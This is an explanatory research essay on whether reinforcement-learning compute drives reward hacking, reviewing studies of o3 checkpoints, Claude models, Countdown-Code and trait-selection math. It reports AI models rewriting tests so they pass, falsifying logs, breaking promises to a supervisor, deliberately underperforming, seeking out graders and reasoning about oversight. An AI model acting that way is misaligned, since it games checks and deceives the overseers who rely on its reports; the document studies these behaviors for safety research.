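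Scale may make such accidents harder to avoid. OpenAI says that faulty infrastructure and subtle configuration errors, combined with the size of its runs, make it hard to ensure that a model can solve every problem as intended. A defender of the compute hypothesis can argue that large runs will always contain flawed tasks, so more training will always give models more practice at exploiting them.

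But the number of flawed tasks can grow without their share growing. The compute spent on reinforcing exploits, $E$, depends on total compute $C$ and on the share $q$ of it that rewards exploits:

$$\log_{10} E = \log_{10} C + \log_{10} q$$

If a developer increases compute tenfold but cuts the share of training that rewards cheating from 1% to 0.1%, the model gets no more practice at cheating. Such a cut is plausible. In Thaman's tests, simple protections reduced exploits by a factor of eight. Equally effective repairs during training would offset an eightfold increase in compute, or about 0.9 units on the logarithmic axis. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, although its own account shows that the rest can do a lot of harm.

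Two experiments from 2026 changed what the training rewarded. In August, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. The model cheated and hacked in many tests, including a simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack.

Outside graded work, though, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. So this model could score far above the ordinary one on a graph of cheating on graded tasks, yet no differently on a graph of everyday conduct. The experiment supports the view that the choice of environments matters a great deal. It would rule out an effect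 of compute only if the two models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared two models trained with equal compute. They trained one on the company's standard reinforcement-learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of those tasks with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

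The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking, scheming and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. Another model, whose replacement conversations were all about health, scored 40.0% on a test of cheating at impossible programming tasks, where higher scores mean less cheating. The baseline scored 13.6%.

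As a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with the same compute and conversations as the second model, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of beneficial traits. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant gain over the baseline, whereas the second model improved significantly on seven. The difference therefore came from what the grader rewarded.

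Some of the improvement could come from caution, since the second model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which neither model refused, the second model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It is harder to rule out that the model did better because it recognized the tests. On the 16 evaluations built from real user data, it did better on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The gains didn't come with a loss of capability, as the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

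OpenAI's study shows that the same amount of reinforcement learning can produce less misbehavior, and Anthropic's shows how badly a model can turn out when its environments reward cheating. Compute may still matter, since doubling the training with the same flawed graders may well produce more cheating. But that effect depends on the graders, so a slope of misbehavior against compute, averaged over many developers' graders, doesn't measure the effect of compute alone.

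How a developer presents a task during training can also matter. In experiments at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), reward hacking led to wider misalignment such as sabotage. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists preventing the hacking, varied safety training and inoculation prompting as measures that worked in those experiments. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to do so later without the instruction. Two training runs could therefore use the same compute and reward the same hacks but produce models that behave differently.

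### Whether the relation holds for later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited more of Thaman's tasks than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was probably trained with more reinforcement learning.

Safety training may be hiding the effect of compute. Reinforcement learning may have made the newer model more inclined to cheat, and Anthropic may then have trained it not to. OpenAI saw a similar change in o3, which falsified a log in nearly every test run before safety training and almost never after release. A forecaster who believes this explanation would still expect the underlying tendency to grow with compute, and worry about situations that safety training doesn't cover.

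Alternatively, reinforcement-learning compute may have no stable effect on misbehavior. Anthropic could have fixed its graders, rewarded honest reports of failure or chosen tasks the model could complete, so that extra compute never made the model more inclined to cheat. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. This is consistent with there being no stable effect, though safety training could also have produced the rise.

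Several tests would help tell the two readings apart:

- **Test the models before safety training.** If a late checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 from before its safety training cheats much more than the same kind of checkpoint of 3.7 Sonnet, safety training is hiding something. If it cheats less, more compute did not produce more cheating in this pair.
- **Make the grader visible.** Thaman's instructions never mention evaluation. Qi and colleagues' model behaved badly outside its usual tasks only when it knew about a grader. If Sonnet 4.5 has a hidden tendency of this kind, its exploit rate should jump when the prompt describes how a program will score the work.
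- **Try to wear the safety training away.** Testers could fine-tune both models briefly on the same bad examples and see whether cheating returns faster in Sonnet 4.5. Jagadeesh and colleagues did something similar with harmful medical advice. On three broader alignment tests, a model with beneficial-trait training lost 0.26 points less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a model from before reinforcement learning.

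The last test needs careful controls. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that their baseline had no reinforcement learning, so the greater resistance might come from a large amount of training of any kind. If so, more compute could make good behaviors as well as bad ones harder to remove.

The existing results on harder tasks provide little support for the hidden-effect reading. If harder tasks exposed a stronger hidden tendency in the newer model, Sonnet 4.5, we would expect its exploit rate to rise more than 3.7 Sonnet's. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose by 1.8 points, which isn't significant on its own, while 3.7 Sonnet's rose by 4.3.

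Outsiders can't run the checkpoint test on Claude, so the question stays open. People who believe in a hidden effect should say in advance what they expect such a checkpoint to show, because otherwise they can explain away any low rate by saying that safety training hid the effect. The choice between the readings matters less for forecasting how released models will behave, because under either one, reinforcement-learning compute doesn't predict the rate of misbehavior unless the forecaster also knows what else the developer did.

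The relation might also hold for one kind of misbehavior but not another. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between alignment evaluations. That is more than chance would produce, so the evaluations have something in common, but a model's rank on one only weakly predicts its rank on most of the others.

### The agreement across four developers

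The best reply to all of these objections is that at all four companies Thaman tested, the model whose post-training relies more on reinforcement learning exploits more. Thaman doesn't claim this rules out capability or training data as explanations, but argues that one company's peculiar training methods can hardly explain the same result at all four.

That argument is sound within its limits. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the gaps at OpenAI and DeepSeek are each large. Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The table shows the change between two models from each developer, from the one that relies less on reinforcement learning to the one that relies more on it.

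| Developer | Models compared | Change in exploit rate (points) | Change in tasks solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o3 | +10.9 | +8.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek | V3 to R1-Zero | +13.3 | +3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | +3.9 | −2.2 |

At three of the four companies, the model that cheats more also solves more tasks. The exception is Anthropic, where 3.7 Sonnet cheats more but is less capable than the model it is paired with. However, that pair is also evidence against compute as the explanation for cheating.

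Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploits more than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as expected, but it also solved more tasks, so capability again confounds the comparison. In order of release, the three Claude Sonnet models have exploit rates of 0.6%, 3.9% and 0%. A change in how Anthropic trained its models explains this rise and fall more easily than steadily growing compute does.

The agreement supports the view that exploit rates differ between kinds of post-training. The five models that Thaman classifies as "RL-reasoning" have an average exploit rate of 9.6%, compared with 0.4% for the four named as "production-aligned". This gap is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model or designing its training, even if capability explains part of it.

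Thaman's comparison does not support a dose-response relation, in which more of the same training produces more misbehavior. The two groups received different mixtures of training, and a sudden step between them fits their average exploit rates as well as a steady rise with compute. Within the reasoning group, R1-Zero has the highest exploit rate, although o3 probably had more reinforcement-learning compute. A dose-response test needs several versions of one model that differ only in how much of the same training they received.

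## Checkpoints and controlled training runs

Every reinforcement-learning run produces checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. An early checkpoint and a late one share a starting model, a developer and an algorithm, and their training tasks usually come from the same collection. The later one includes all the compute of the earlier one, so a researcher can rank them by compute without estimating it.

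If the developer also publishes step numbers, the ratio of compute between two checkpoints can be estimated. By step 10,400, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had gone through ten times as many updates as by step 1,040, and had used more than ten times as much compute because its attempts grew longer. An error in the model's size, which could greatly change the compute estimate for a closed model, cancels out of this ratio.

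A model's capability can change during a training run. R1-Zero, for example, became far better at mathematics, and a late checkpoint may cheat more only because it can find more exploits. Regression can't separate the effect of compute from that of capability within a single run, since the two rise together. A developer may also change the training partway through by dropping tasks that the model has mastered, repairing a grader or, as DeepSeek did, raising the limit on attempt length.

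Successive checkpoints also aren't independent. With four checkpoints, a rate that drifted up or down at random would move in the same direction all three times in a quarter of runs. A steady trend in one run is therefore much weaker evidence than the same trend in several runs.

Researchers who run the training themselves can train two copies of the same checkpoint for the same number of updates, changing only the grader or the tasks between them. Those outside the large developers have to do this with small open models.

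### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues carried out the most informative checkpoint study so far, on OpenAI's o3. The study measures reward-seeking by how closely a model's behavior follows its beliefs about the grader when researchers change those beliefs.

They began with choices of coding style that have no right answer. One is whether to build a list with a comprehension, which takes a single line, or with a loop that adds items one at a time. The procedure for one such choice is:

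1. A language model writes thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. It writes a matching collection for a world in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on each collection, which contains about 9,200 documents and 20 million tokens.
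4. Both copies then work on the same ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what graders and people prefer but never show an AI model acting on those preferences. If they did, the copies could be imitating what they had read. Stating the preference in the prompt would be easier, but a model might not believe it, or might recognize the test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

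Each collection of documents has to describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what someone else prefers. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference, and models inferred the preferences of the others from it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and started writing them. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions could infer that users like them and write them for the users' sake.

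The result is a gap between the two copies:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions when the grader favors them, and $R_2$ is the same share when the grader favors loops. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. If the shares are 60% and 30%, the gap is 1.25. Using log odds allows a fair comparison between habits that start at different rates, since a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

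To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three on short Python tasks, but on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this partly to weak training of that version and partly to gpt-oss-120b favoring the grader from the start. That is plausible, but it means a small positive gap is weak evidence by itself. A change in the gap between two checkpoints is more reliable, because any bias in the documents affects both checkpoints.

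### From early to late in o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They used three style choices and added two authorities, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, to the grader and users. The four authorities form six pairs. For each pair and style choice, they fine-tuned two copies of the checkpoint, for a total of 36 models per checkpoint.

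Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in the grader's favor against users, the leadership and EU law all trended upward from early to late training. For each, the estimated probability that the gap had grown from the earliest to the latest checkpoint was 1.000. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

The average combines evaluations with very different results. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test called Broken Promises Coding. It was smaller on real-world programming exercises and on coding tasks that include a moral dilemma, and with some pairs of authorities the gap may even have shrunk. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the models may have recalled the implanted documents less often on those tasks.

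Broken Promises Coding also tests a choice with higher stakes than one of style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then gets a coding task that it can complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

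| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preferences over the leadership's in both conditions. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though the leadership in those documents preferred a finished task. In one hand-picked run from the other condition, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that its answer would probably go to a grader that runs unit tests. It made the promise, then broke it by using the tool.

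The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did make it more honest. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level, probably because reading so much about promises made the model pay more attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore the more reliable result, and it also grew on a second test, in which the model can falsify a log.

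Højmark and colleagues found that the increase is not adequately explained by late checkpoints being better at absorbing documents, or by their thinking for longer and so recalling more. The pairs without the grader support this conclusion, because better absorption should have widened the gaps in those pairs too, at least where the model had some preference between the two authorities.

The main difficulty in plotting misbehavior against compute is that the study's main text gives only the order of the checkpoints. The difference in promise-breaking grew by 62 points between the early and late checkpoints. That is 62 points per order of magnitude if their compute differs by a factor of ten, but 31 if it differs by a factor of a hundred. Even the correct slope would describe only one run by one developer, on short programming tasks. Placing the run on the same plot as a DeepSeek run would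 also require an absolute compute figure for at least one checkpoint.

### More reasoning about graders, little observed hacking

Earlier work on the same run examined the model's written reasoning. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues reported the model's growing awareness of alignment tests. In March 2026, OpenAI published Schoen and Nitishinskaya's follow-up, which studies a broader habit they call metagaming. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of its scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

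During training, metagaming rose on hard engineering tests as well as alignment tests. In the log-falsification test, the share of samples with metagaming climbed steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

In the quiz test where a score above a threshold blocks deployment, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training. When the researchers reversed only the incentive, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment, they found no such increase. The prompt stated openly in both versions that the model was being evaluated. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to reason about evaluation when it might affect what the model should do, rather than every time.

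Later checkpoints also searched their environment for a grader more often. But OpenAI reports that the rate of observed successful reward hacking across all the training environments remained very low. In a test where the model can give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell during training, with no significant net change. On many other alignment tests, the rate increased or stayed similarly high.

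This run rewarded few detected exploits, yet the model became more attentive to graders, which complicates the hypothesis that training drives misbehavior by rewarding exploits. The model may have become more attentive because thinking about the grader also helps with honest work, just as a programmer who asks what the hidden tests might check will often write better code. If so, fixing every exploitable grader might not stop reward-seeking from growing, although it would remove many opportunities to act on it. Alternatively, the model may have hacked more often than OpenAI's monitors detected.

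One can also object to the idea of "the grader", because a model in training meets thousands of scoring programs, with no single person or machine behind them whose approval it could seek. Schoen, who worked on all three studies, agreed in a forum comment that the grader isn't an actual human who approves or disapproves, and thought it didn't seem to be some other human authority either. But he replied that in enough environments there is one conceptual grader, and that models both reason about it and search for it.

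The model's reasoning can be interpreted in different ways. Over the run, the model increasingly used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual review. It also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for many things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. OpenAI concedes that the reason for a misaligned action can't be read directly from the reasoning. The experiment with implanted beliefs avoids this problem by comparing the model's actions under two beliefs.

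None of these checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released. The released model almost never falsified the log, but metagaming changed much less consistently across tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The checkpoint results show how capabilities training affected the model before later stages altered it, so they don't measure the misbehavior of a released model. In ordinary use, the habit seems to be rare, at least in writing. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled recent internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

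### A small model with a known loophole

Small experiments are less realistic but easier to control. In *Countdown-Code*, the model gets a few numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle, it can change the target to something easier or rewrite the test to always pass.

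Training rewards the model for passing the test and for correct formatting. Separately, the researchers check the arithmetic against the original puzzle and count an attempt as reward hacking if it passes the test with a wrong answer. This avoids relying on a monitor to judge whether the model cheated, which is a weakness of nearly every measurement on frontier models.

The experiment is most useful for separating the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight off-the-shelf models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzles, although the loophole was available throughout.

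The researchers then took the models that hadn't learned to hack and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do. But o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and those solutions passed too. About 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

After fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. The models that learned to hack did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Neither stage alone was enough to produce this behavior in these two models. Testing them only after fine-tuning would therefore have missed the problem, while studying only the reinforcement learning would have missed the role of fine-tuning.

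The fine-tuning examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always removed the check from the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, left the test file untouched and changed the target number.

Another experiment fixed the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. When 5% were hacks, Qwen2.5-3B settled at a hacking rate of about 19% during reinforcement learning. At 10% or 20%, it reached roughly 45–52%. A plot would show these Qwen versions at nearly the same reinforcement-learning compute, even though their hacking rates differ by more than a factor of two. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three shares, and a larger share only made it reach that rate sooner.

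Some models did not readily learn to hack. Llama3.1-8B, for example, hardly hacked at all even after the contaminated fine-tuning, and the researchers suggest that differences in its earlier training may be the reason. This is a reason not to apply the numbers to frontier models, which are far larger and train on many thousands of varied tasks. The evidence from HumanEval that hacking spreads beyond the puzzles also comes from models that went through both stages.

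Removing examples of a bad behavior before fine-tuning may not stop a model from learning it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had acquired from fine-tuning, including a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples left the trait in place, but having a different teacher model answer the same prompts removed it. If reward hacking spreads in the same way, a student model could inherit it from a teacher that learned it through reinforcement learning, even if the developer deletes every visible hack. This is a guess, because the paper didn't test reward hacking.

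### Rewarding hacks on purpose

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known experiment in a more realistic setting. It studies reward hacking in the kind of environments Anthropic uses to train its products. Wider misalignment followed the hacking, and Højmark and colleagues attribute this to models treating the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task.

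OpenAI ran part of the same set of evaluations on the o3 run and found no misaligned behavior or reasoning of that kind. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because observed hacking stayed very low in o3's training, while Anthropic's researchers studied models that had learned to hack. If hacking spreads to other misbehavior only when the model recognizes it as unwanted, then two runs with the same compute could have very different side effects. Qi and colleagues' later Claude model misbehaved mainly when it could see a grader, which suggests that the spread also has limits.

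Tests using the method of opposite beliefs link hacking to reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks whose test files they could edit, and both learned to edit them. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals the same documents about graders, users and others. On short Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the trained version.

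The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them. Redwood Research's impression was that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and more explicitly, which matches the larger shift. But the comparison lacks a third version of each model, trained for equally long on tasks with protected tests. Without it, we can't tell how much of the shift came from the hacking and how much from additional reinforcement learning of any kind.

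### From the amount of training to its pressures

If compute alone doesn't determine what a model learns, researchers need a way to measure what does. Redwood Research proposed a qualitative account, the behavioral selection model. It predicts that training will favor a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behavior gets the pattern selected, and that the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was before training.

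Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to quantify such arguments. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any feature of a model's attempts that a researcher can score, such as lying or mentioning a grader. Apollo Research says it has verified the framework empirically across different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The goal is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

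A related calculation from evolutionary biology shows how this works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait through a population. In the simplest case, it becomes

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

Here $T_t$ is the average level of the trait before an update, $s$ is the trait's score in a given attempt, and $\omega_t$ is the factor by which the update changes the probability of that attempt. The trait becomes more common if the update makes the attempts that show it more likely. The grader doesn't need to reward the trait, or even detect it.

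Suppose a grader checks only the final answer, and half of a model's attempts pass. An update then makes each passing attempt 1.2 times as likely and each failing one 0.8 times as likely. The model reasons about the grader in a fifth of all attempts.

| Passing attempts that mention the grader | Failing attempts that mention it | Share of all attempts before the update | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
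| 30% | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 18% |

All three updates use the same compute and raise the pass rate from 50% to 60%, but the trait rises, stays level or falls depending on the update. *Trait Hitchhiking* shows the same thing in a simulation small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. The simulation keeps the rewards fixed and changes only which answers have the trait, so the reward curves are identical but the trait follows a different course in each case.

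Researchers can also add up the covariance separately for each group of training tasks. If coding tasks raised a model's rate of cheating by 3 points and safety tasks lowered it by 4, the total would fall by 1 point, but the separate sums would show that the coding tasks still increased cheating. A plot of finished models can't show this because it includes only the total.

By itself, the Price equation is bookkeeping, because it describes an update that has already happened. Prediction requires working out from the rewards how the probabilities will change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts this for training that compares attempts within a group, as DeepSeek's method does. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that show a behavior, and suppose those attempts score $g$ standard deviations higher than the rest. Relative to the group average, they are ahead by $g(1 - \pi)$ and the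 others are behind by $g\pi$. Each kind pushes the model in proportion to how common it is, so the two pushes add up to

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2 \kappa \eta \, g \, \pi (1 - \pi)$$

where $L$ is the log-odds of the behavior and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A rare behavior grows slowly at first even if it pays well, because few attempts are there to reinforce it. The table shows how much training the behavior needs to reach half of all attempts, if its advantage stays constant. The unit is the amount needed from a starting share of 10% with the full advantage.

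| Share after fine-tuning | Training needed with the full advantage | With half the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 8.1 | 16 |

A behavior with no advantage doesn't become more common, however much compute the developer uses, and one with a disadvantage becomes rarer. For a behavior with an advantage, the equation predicts a long period of little growth and then a fast rise, which a straight line against the logarithm of compute would describe badly. Hacking in *Countdown-Code* had a similar delayed takeoff, which came earlier when a larger share of the examples was contaminated.

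The Beam report says that the starting share and the advantage together predicted changes during reinforcement learning more accurately than the starting share alone. Its published comparison covers gains in reward for training components aimed at different principles, with the constant fitted to one run. It does not show that the formula can predict cheating by a frontier developer's model, which may discover an exploit that never appeared after fine-tuning. The starting share would then be zero in any sample, and the formula would not predict the exploit.

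The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favors reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity lets it prevail over those habits even if it is very rare at the start. Two runs with equal compute could therefore differ in reward-seeking if one used a hundred similar tasks and the other a hundred unrelated ones. Nobody appears to have tested this on a frontier run.

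Measuring these pressures requires the score and text of individual rollouts and the checkpoints from before and after the updates. Outsiders have almost none of this data, though developers have all of it for their own runs. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI that works toward embedded evaluations, which could give an outside group some of that access. The results still wouldn't put two companies' models on a common scale of compute, but a developer doesn't need that scale to find out which of its own training tasks make a model more likely to cheat.
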